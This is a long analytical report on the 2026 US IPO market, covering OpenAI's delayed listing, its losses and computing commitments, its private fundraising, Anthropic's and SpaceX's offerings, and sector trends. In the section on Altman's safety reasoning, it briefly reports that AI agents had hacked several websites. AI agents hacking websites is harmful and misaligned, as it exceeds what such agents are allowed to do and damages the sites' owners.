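A confidential filing commits a company to very little. Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, the agency reviews a draft privately if the company confirms that it will publish the filing and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before any road show. The company does not have to set a date or a price. If it drops the offering, the draft may stay confidential permanently, according to the legal website LexBlog.

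The slow part of an IPO, responding to the SEC's comments, is therefore finished before the company has to decide when to list. Morningstar's *OpenAI Joins the Mega-AI Lab IPO Race, but Timing Is Uncertain* explains that the company can then choose its date for other reasons. Anthropic published its filing almost five months after submitting its draft, then priced its shares 23 days later.

This makes the filing an option, a right to go public without the duty to do so. Suppose a company wants to sell 5% of its shares next spring, when the market is equally likely to value it at $1.3 trillion or $700 billion. If it has to sell, it raises either $65 billion or $35 billion. If it can wait, it takes the $65 billion in a good market and turns down the $35 billion in a bad one. But waiting only helps if the company can pay its bills in the meantime.

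OpenAI has not published any terms, so waiting in private also avoids the damage that Clear Street suffered when it cut its published terms on the day of pricing. But the leaks removed some of this protection. Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese group that has committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, fell more than 12% the day after the *Times* report, according to Quartz.

### Reasons for waiting

OpenAI's advisers cited SpaceX's falling share price as a warning. On June 25 SpaceX closed at $153, down from a peak of $202 about a week earlier but still 13% above its offer price, so at that point the warning was more about volatility than about losses for IPO investors. SpaceX fell below its offer price in July but had recovered by late October, and Anthropic then listed during another slump in AI shares. SpaceX's fall may explain OpenAI's hesitation in June, but it is a weaker explanation for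 the rest of the year.

OpenAI's accounts are a better reason. It had a net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Quartz. Its costs and expenses were $34 billion, so about $21 billion of the loss came from running the business. The other $17.6 billion came from items outside its operations, possibly including accounting charges like the one that produced most of Anthropic's net loss. Even without those items, OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. It has said it does not expect a profit until 2030, Nolan reported, and it projects that it will burn $85 billion of cash in 2028, according to The Paypers.

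Most of that money will go on computing power. Estimates of OpenAI's commitments range from about $600 billion by 2030 (Quartz) to $1.4 trillion by 2033 (Nolan's January report), though they cover different periods and probably different contracts. In *OpenAI*, a PitchBook research note from April, Rolfes (2026) put the total at $1.15 trillion and pointed out that these payments stay fixed even if revenue disappoints. The contract with the software and cloud company Oracle alone requires OpenAI to pay $60 billion a year from 2027, more than its projected revenue for that year.

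This schedule makes a long delay risky. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, investors will see its growth for all of 2026 before most of the first year's Oracle payments appear in its accounts. With a listing later that year, they would see more of the cost.

The comparison with Anthropic also gave OpenAI a reason to wait, at least in the spring. Rolfes wrote that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets after losing coding and business customers to Anthropic, which had only one-twelfth of OpenAI's computing obligations. The gap in obligations has since narrowed. One-twelfth of OpenAI's $1.15 trillion is about $96 billion, and by November Anthropic had commitments of $895 billion.

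Anthropic's lead in revenue is clearer. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was almost three times Anthropic's, but that Anthropic had overtaken it by August. OpenAI hoped to triple its revenue to about $39 billion in 2026, while Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months. But OpenAI won back some market share in the third quarter, and a few more quarters like that would strengthen its prospectus. Brockman said in November that most of OpenAI's revenue now came from businesses.

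Altman himself argued in his June message that a delay could be an advantage if AI systems began to create better AI systems, because "technology and the world may change in surprising ways". In September he told *Fortune* that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", given what was happening with AI safety. AI agents had recently hacked several websites, and Altman wanted OpenAI to be free to make decisions that might not suit its shareholders. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) also concluded that markets were not to blame for the delay.

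He had already made this argument to his staff in June, three months before the interview. But the same message said that OpenAI's need for money to pay for computing could bring the IPO forward, so safety was never the only consideration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for slower AI development in September, and his company listed two months later. Anthropic's founders and trust kept control, as Musk did at SpaceX. OpenAI could probably make a similar arrangement, but it would still have to publish quarterly results and face daily changes in its share price.

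### Private money as a substitute

OpenAI could wait to list because it had raised $122 billion privately in March, more than SpaceX or Anthropic raised from the public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $110 billion came from Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion) and SoftBank ($30 billion). Smaller companies cannot count on such backers. The round was another case of circular spending, because Amazon also sells OpenAI computing power and Nvidia sells it chips.

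Amazon had made $35 billion of its investment conditional on an IPO or a technical milestone, which could have pushed OpenAI to list early. However, 李's *IPO前再套现* reports that Amazon had completed the full $50 billion investment by August 1. OpenAI had not listed by then, so the condition evidently did not force it to.

Employees also add to the pressure to list, because they hold shares they cannot easily sell. Altman told staff in June that they would soon be able to sell some at $687.69 each. In August OpenAI completed a sale of about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. At $687.69 each, that is about 10 million shares, or slightly under 1% of the company.

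OpenAI bought $7 billion of shares from its employees, whereas outside investors such as SoftBank had bought the shares in earlier staff sales, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The sale let employees cash out without an IPO, but it left OpenAI with that much less to spend on computing.

OpenAI went back to private investors in September, seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. People close to the deal called it an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). By late October the valuation was down to $1.25 trillion. OpenAI then cut its target to $20 billion after some investors reduced their commitments during a selloff in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion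 Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company had raised $11 billion by November 7.

OpenAI was struggling to raise the remaining $9 billion in early December, so it gave investors more time. According to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), one financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that none of the firm's wealthy clients wanted to take part and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

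The new valuation was still 47% above March's and above the $1 trillion Altman had insisted on in June. But OpenAI had sold less than 1% of the company at that price, and an IPO on the scale of Anthropic's would need buyers for several times as much. The $11 billion would also cover only about two months of the Oracle payments due in 2027. Private money has let OpenAI delay a listing, but it is unlikely to replace one unless the large technology companies again invest on the scale they did in March.

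SoftBank may find it harder to help next time. It took out a $40 billion bridge loan to fund its OpenAI commitments and has to repay it in March 2027, possibly before OpenAI lists.

### What a late listing risks

In the April note, subtitled "The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait", Rolfes considered a listing in 2026 unrealistic and expected one in mid- to late 2027. Rolfes thought that OpenAI was not ready to list, but that waiting would put it at a disadvantage because the first AI developer to list would set the multiple by which investors judge the others.

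Anthropic has now set that multiple, calculated here as its fully diluted value divided by its annualized third-quarter revenue. The table applies it to the $39 billion of revenue that OpenAI hoped for in 2026.

| Anthropic's share price | Anthropic's value divided by revenue | OpenAI's value at the same multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85, lowest in November | 20 | $0.77tn |
| $83, offer price | 22 | $0.86tn |
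| About $121, December 3 close | 32 | $1.26tn |

At Anthropic's offer price, OpenAI would be worth about what investors paid in March, well short of the $1.25 trillion it sought in November. This may be why investors hesitated. Faisal reports that they had become cautious because Anthropic priced its shares well below the $2 trillion valuation discussed early on. By December 3, Anthropic's shares had risen enough that the same comparison valued OpenAI at almost exactly its asking price.

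The estimates are rough. If OpenAI meets its goal, its annualized revenue should be above $39 billion by the end of 2026, which would raise all three values. But its sales have grown more slowly than Anthropic's, so investors would probably pay a lower multiple for them.

OpenAI can also no longer benefit from the scarcity of AI shares, as it had hoped to in January. SpaceX and Anthropic have since raised about $180 billion from the public between them, and funds that bought Anthropic may not want a second large holding in the same business. They can also check OpenAI's claims about growth and margins against Anthropic's published accounts, which they couldn't have done if OpenAI had listed first.

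## The rest of the 2026 IPO market

The February selloff interrupted US listings for about two months. From late April to early July, companies sold shares at the fastest pace since 2021, though very few were software companies. The market weakened again in mid-July, and this time many of the companies in trouble expected to profit from AI. Some investors also worried that the giant offerings were taking money that smaller companies needed.

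### More money from fewer companies

The table leaves out blank-check companies (SPACs), which raise cash and then look for a business to buy. Most figures come from Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) and the firm's later updates. The third-quarter figures come from Nasdaq's research institute, as reported in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq IPOs Fall to 46 as Issuers Reconsider Listing Timing* (2026).

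| | IPOs, 2025 | Raised, 2025 | IPOs, 2026 | Raised, 2026 | 2026 without SpaceX and SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 53 | $8.5bn | 35 | $9.9bn | $9.9bn |
| Second quarter | 44 | $7.0bn | 48 | $104.8bn | $29.8bn |
| Third quarter | 64 | $15.3bn | 26 | $34.0bn | $7.5bn |
| Nine months | 161 | $30.8bn | 109 | $148.7bn | $47.2bn |

The previous annual record for IPO proceeds was $142.4 billion, from 397 IPOs in 2021, according to Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2025 Annual Review*. By September 8, 2026, companies had raised $146 billion, and Anthropic's offering brought the total to at least $227 billion. That exceeds the top of Goldman Sachs's February forecast range, which was almost $200 billion. Excluding SpaceX, SK hynix and Anthropic, companies had raised slightly more by the end of September than in all of 2025, but only a third of the 2021 total.

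The number of companies going public fell by about a third. Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026) still forecast 200 IPOs for the year, close to the 202 in 2025, but only about 118 had taken place by the end of October. The average IPO in the first half of 2026, excluding SpaceX, raised about $480 million, three times as much as a year earlier.

The SEC (2026), however, counted 208 IPOs in the first half of the year, up from 180. Its count is far higher than Renaissance Capital's, probably because it includes SPACs and very small companies. PwC's *US Capital Markets Watch Q3 2026* (2026) found that 153 SPACs went public in the first nine months, up from 100 a year earlier, so SPACs may account for all of the increase in the SEC's count.

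Companies kept going public in February as software shares fell. The advisory firm Stout (2026), which also uses a wide count, recorded 40 IPOs that month, the most in any month of the first half, and 16 in March. Part of that drop was seasonal. Smith pointed out on February 22 that companies were preparing their annual accounts, as they do every year at that time.

Investors had money to spend during the lull. Companies worldwide raised $211 billion by selling shares in the first quarter, the most for a first quarter since 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Mega IPOs set to test US market depth despite volatility* (2026). In the United States, IPOs picked up in the second half of April. Renaissance Capital (2026) reported that April's 13 IPOs raised $7.3 billion, more than double the ten-year average for the month.

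### Almost no software

Software companies largely missed the recovery. Stout counted 11 IPOs in technology, media and telecommunications in the first half of 2026, 6% of the total, down from 14% in 2025. The category probably includes chipmakers, in which case there were even fewer software IPOs.

By early March, 11 US companies backed by venture capital had gone public in 2026, and none was a software company, according to Crunchbase data in *SaaS IPO Drought Persists as Construction Tech, Biotech Lead 2026 Market* (2026). CryptoRank (2026) also found no new IPO filings from venture-backed companies worth over $1 billion that sell software by subscription, though some may have filed confidentially. Clear Street got far enough for investors to turn it down, but most of the missing software companies did not.

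Valuations fell after the February selloff, but the owners of software companies mostly declined to sell at the new prices. In February, Smith had thought the risk of AI disruption would lower valuations but leave most of the year's expected technology IPOs in place. He saw a "silver lining" in the selloff because investors would absorb that risk before the IPO boom instead of after it.

They could decline because private investors were willing to fund them. Joan Farre-Mensa, a finance professor at the University of Illinois Chicago, said in Marketplace's *IPOs are soaring. The AI boom isn't the only reason* (2026) that companies can now raise much more private capital before they list. Liftoff, which came back in June at a lower price, wanted to pay down its debt, a reason to sell that many venture-backed companies lack. It priced its offering above the marketed range, which suggests that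 investors would also have bought shares in other software companies if the owners had accepted similar cuts.

### Who sold shares instead

EquipmentShare, which rents out construction equipment, raised more than $700 million in January. The satellite maker York Space also listed early in the year, and SOLV Energy's shares jumped in the week that Clear Street's offering collapsed. Forgent Power Solutions, which makes electrical equipment, had the largest IPO of the first quarter, raising $1.5 billion. The Japanese payments company PayPay, with $880 million, and Janus Living, which owns housing for the elderly, with $840 million, were next, according to Renaissance Capital.

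PayPay, a financial technology company like Clear Street and AGI, sold shares in the same quarter, so investors had not rejected the whole sector.

The heating and cooling equipment maker Madison Air, the defense contractor Arxis, and the nuclear reactor developer X-energy each raised more than $1 billion in April. In May the AI chip designer Cerebras raised $5.6 billion, about half of the $11.5 billion raised that month. The monthly total was the highest since November 2021, Renaissance Capital reported. INNIO, which makes engines for power generation, raised $2.4 billion in the second quarter.

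SK hynix, a South Korean maker of memory chips, raised $26.5 billion in July by selling American depositary receipts, certificates that trade in the United States and represent foreign shares. The company was already listed in South Korea, so whether the sale counts as an IPO is debatable. PwC evidently leaves it out, since its third-quarter total is $6.1 billion from 18 IPOs.

Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 1Q 2026 Quarterly Review* (2026) applied Smith's label "AI-resistant" to businesses that sold well in the first quarter, especially in power infrastructure. An AI model cannot copy an electrical transformer or a solar farm, but demand for power equipment in 2026 depended heavily on new data centers, so the label fits Forgent and SOLV Energy less well than it fits a furniture maker. Many investors who moved from software into power companies were therefore still betting on AI and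 could lose money if technology companies cut their spending.

IPOs of at least $100 million returned an average of 3% in the first quarter of 2026 and 16% in the second. Renaissance Capital's index of recent listings rose 37% in the second quarter, compared with 13% for the S&P 500.

### Trouble for the AI buildout

The data center operator Csquare and the nuclear fuel maker Standard Nuclear struggled in mid-July, when AI infrastructure shares fell. Csquare had already priced its shares at a steep discount to its peers, Smith wrote, but those peers paid dividends and Csquare was losing money. Its shares had fallen about 25% by early October, according to PwC.

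Companies with no connection to AI were not necessarily safer. The sandwich chain Jersey Mike's raised $1 billion, but its shares then fell 27%, slightly more than Csquare's.

PwC reported that in September companies postponed or withdrew six sizable offerings that had already reached the market. *AI-related IPOs postponed as investors grow cautious* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Holtec Nuclear and SoftBank's SB Energy, which both supply the AI buildout, put off their listings after investors resisted. Oura, which makes health-tracking smart rings, postponed its offering on September 29, hours before it was due to price its shares.

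SB Energy develops power plants and data centers. It reportedly wanted a valuation of $50 billion, about 235 times its 2025 revenue of $213 million. SpaceX had sold its shares at 95 times revenue. SB Energy justified the valuation by pointing to orders worth almost half a trillion dollars. OpenAI and Nvidia were major customers of the company and also investors in it, another example of circular spending. OpenAI was also delaying its own IPO at the time, which gave investors a reason to ask how many of those orders would turn into revenue.

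Goswami noted that SoftBank was attracting healthy demand in the same week for risky bonds to fund its investment in OpenAI. Investors were still willing to finance AI but were more careful about companies further down the supply chain. Bondholders also receive a fixed return and have a claim ahead of shareholders, so they can accept a deal without believing the most optimistic forecasts.

The IPO market was worse in October. *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Kepuni Holdings, a small Chinese manufacturer, withdrew its US offering on October 19, and that Gravitics, which develops space systems, cut its offering by 60% the next day. In Seoul, shares in Elice Group fell 32% on their first day because of worries about AI stocks. It was the worst debut ever for a South Korean company raising more than $100 million.

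Ritter told Chittum that companies had pulled their IPOs because they wanted too much money, not because their businesses were bad. "It's a question of price," he said. His explanation fits SB Energy well, but it is less complete for Csquare and Jersey Mike's, which accepted the market's price and whose IPO buyers then lost a quarter of their money.

Kennedy, of Renaissance Capital, described short cycles of AI enthusiasm and fear within a longer investment boom. When fear rises, he told ION Analytics, early-stage companies pull back first and more mature ones take their place. SB Energy fits this pattern, but Holtec withdrew even though it was profitable and had $560 million of sales in the latest year. Its sales had fallen by about a quarter in its last financial year, which may have mattered more to investors than its profits.

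Biotechnology companies did much better. PwC counted 22 biotech IPOs in the first nine months, with an average return of 42%, compared with 2% for all 83 IPOs in its count. If PwC weights every company equally, the other 61 lost about 12% on average, while the S&P 500 gained 12%. Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market* reports that seven of the nine companies that went public in October were in biopharma.

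### War, tariffs and interest rates

Renaissance Capital blamed the weak first quarter on new tariffs, trouble in private credit and war in the Middle East, as well as the technology selloff. The Iran war began on February 28, too late to affect Liftoff, Clear Street or AGI. It probably explains much of the quiet in March, when companies in every sector faced sudden price swings.

The war may also have hurt the autumn market by raising inflation. Brent crude cost more than $111 a barrel on October 23, and PwC listed disrupted energy markets and tariffs among the pressures on prices. On September 16 the Federal Reserve raised its benchmark interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%.

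Higher rates make bonds more attractive, so investors want a higher return from shares. In the valuation formula used earlier, a company whose cash flow grows 5% a year is worth 20 times next year's cash flow when investors require 10%. If they require 10.25%, it is worth about 19 times, a drop of 5%. A company growing 8% a year goes from 50 times to about 44, a drop of 11%. Fast-growing companies lose more because more of their value comes from cash flow in the distant future.

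Even the larger drop is within the discount that IPO buyers normally demand, so one rate increase does not explain six failed offerings. But investors expected more increases, and the September increase came when recent IPOs were already performing badly. PwC also mentioned uncertainty before the November midterm elections. It is impossible to say exactly how much each of these causes contributed to the September failures, but the war and interest rates explain Oura's trouble better than AI does.

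### Do giant offerings take buyers from small ones?

Smith warned on August 30 that a giant IPO on the calendar "could weigh on broader activity", as he had said about SpaceX. An investor told ION Analytics in July that they feared the supply of shares from Anthropic and OpenAI could overwhelm the market.

The simplest version of this argument is about cash. Suppose a fund with $20 billion of assets decides to put 0.3% of them, or $60 million, into SpaceX. If it normally spends $6 million on each small IPO, it can pay for SpaceX by skipping ten of them or by selling a little of each large stock it already owns. Large stocks are easy to sell, so the fund loses little by selling them, and the ten small companies still get their orders.

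The sums are also small relative to the US stock market. Goldman's forecast of $160 billion equaled 0.2% of the market's value, so the $75 billion that SpaceX raised equaled roughly 0.1%. Some of the money came from investors who rarely buy small IPOs. Kristen Grippi of the investment bank Evercore said that foreign and individual investors had absorbed much of the year's supply, according to 中财网's *散户力量推动IPO市场 工业AI链成2026主线* (2026). She put individuals' share at 20% for SpaceX and about 15% for Anthropic.

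PitchBook's estimate for SpaceX was higher, at about 30%. On either figure, institutions had to invest more than $50 billion in a single deal, more than all the IPOs of 2025 raised. They could easily get the money by selling existing holdings, but a fund that sets aside a fixed amount for new listings would have had little left for other companies.

Witheiler had pointed out in February that funds that invest in small and medium-sized companies would not buy the largest ones. Such a fund could buy shares in Liftoff, worth $3.8 billion, but not in SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion.

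Liftoff sold its IPO shares above the proposed price range, which is hard to reconcile with the simple argument that funds were saving their cash for SpaceX. It began trading on June 4, eight days before SpaceX, when fund managers knew the largest IPO in history was coming. If they had been hoarding cash, Liftoff should have had trouble finding buyers. But Liftoff raised $437 million, less than 1% of what SpaceX raised, so even a serious shortage of cash might have left enough for it.

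Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, increased its price range and went public at a valuation of $15.8 billion, and Applied Aerospace & Defense raised $650 million, according to InforCapital's *SpaceX IPO Sets Record Pace* (2026). Renaissance Capital reported that five IPOs priced in the week SpaceX announced its terms, and that two of them raised at least $1 billion each.

A better version of the argument is that analysts and fund managers can study only so many companies at once, so a small company does not want its road show to compete with SpaceX's. The crowded first week of June fits this idea, because companies that priced on June 3 or 4 were finished before investors had to place their final SpaceX orders on June 11. If so, a giant offering shifts the dates of other listings but does not prevent them.

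The monthly totals support this view, with no visible sign that SpaceX displaced other IPOs in June. Subtracting April and May from Renaissance Capital's second-quarter figures leaves roughly 20 IPOs in June. Excluding SpaceX, they raised about $11 billion, almost as much as all the IPOs in May, which had been the best month in more than four years.

July fits the cash argument better. SpaceX and SK hynix raised more than $100 billion in about a month, and Csquare and Standard Nuclear ran into trouble soon afterward. But investors had lost interest in AI infrastructure, not run out of money. A general shortage of cash should have pushed down most kinds of shares. In the week to July 17, Renaissance Capital's index of recent listings fell 8.3%, but the S&P 500 fell only 1.6% and several software stocks rose.

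The long wait for Anthropic's IPO may have hurt other IPOs more than SpaceX's did. In late August, Anthropic seemed likely to list in late September or early October, but it did not list until November 19. Other companies could plan around SpaceX's date but had to guess Anthropic's. Only nine companies went public in October, and the first three IPOs planned for November were all in health care. Specialist funds buy many biotech shares and have little interest in Anthropic, so biotech companies could sell shares even if general funds were waiting for Anthropic.

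Crowding out would produce that pattern, but so would the other causes. SB Energy, Holtec and Oura did approach investors in September, but failed to get the terms they wanted at a time of rising interest rates and falling AI shares. Small IPOs have also been scarce for decades, so a shortage of them could occur without any very large IPOs. Farre-Mensa puts the recent average at about 100 a year, compared with around 300 in the 1980s and 1990s, and links the decline to the growth of private capital.

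Kennedy thinks a giant offering can help other companies because, he told Chittum, investors who profit from IPOs start to put their gains into later ones. This implies that the giant's share price matters more than the amount it raises. Investors in SpaceX's IPO had large gains in June, when smaller deals were selling easily, and were losing money in late July, when bankers became pessimistic about the rest of the year. But the same swings in AI shares moved both SpaceX and the smaller companies, so those swings may explain the change in the IPO market better than SpaceX's price does.

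If Kennedy is right, Anthropic's rise to 46% above its offer price by December 3 should make other IPOs easier to sell. Most of the benefit would come in 2027, since few companies start a road show just before the holidays. Grippi expects more listings next year from health care companies and from suppliers of data centers and power. She said cloud companies that had delayed their IPOs would seek other funding in the coming quarters if the stock market stayed volatile.
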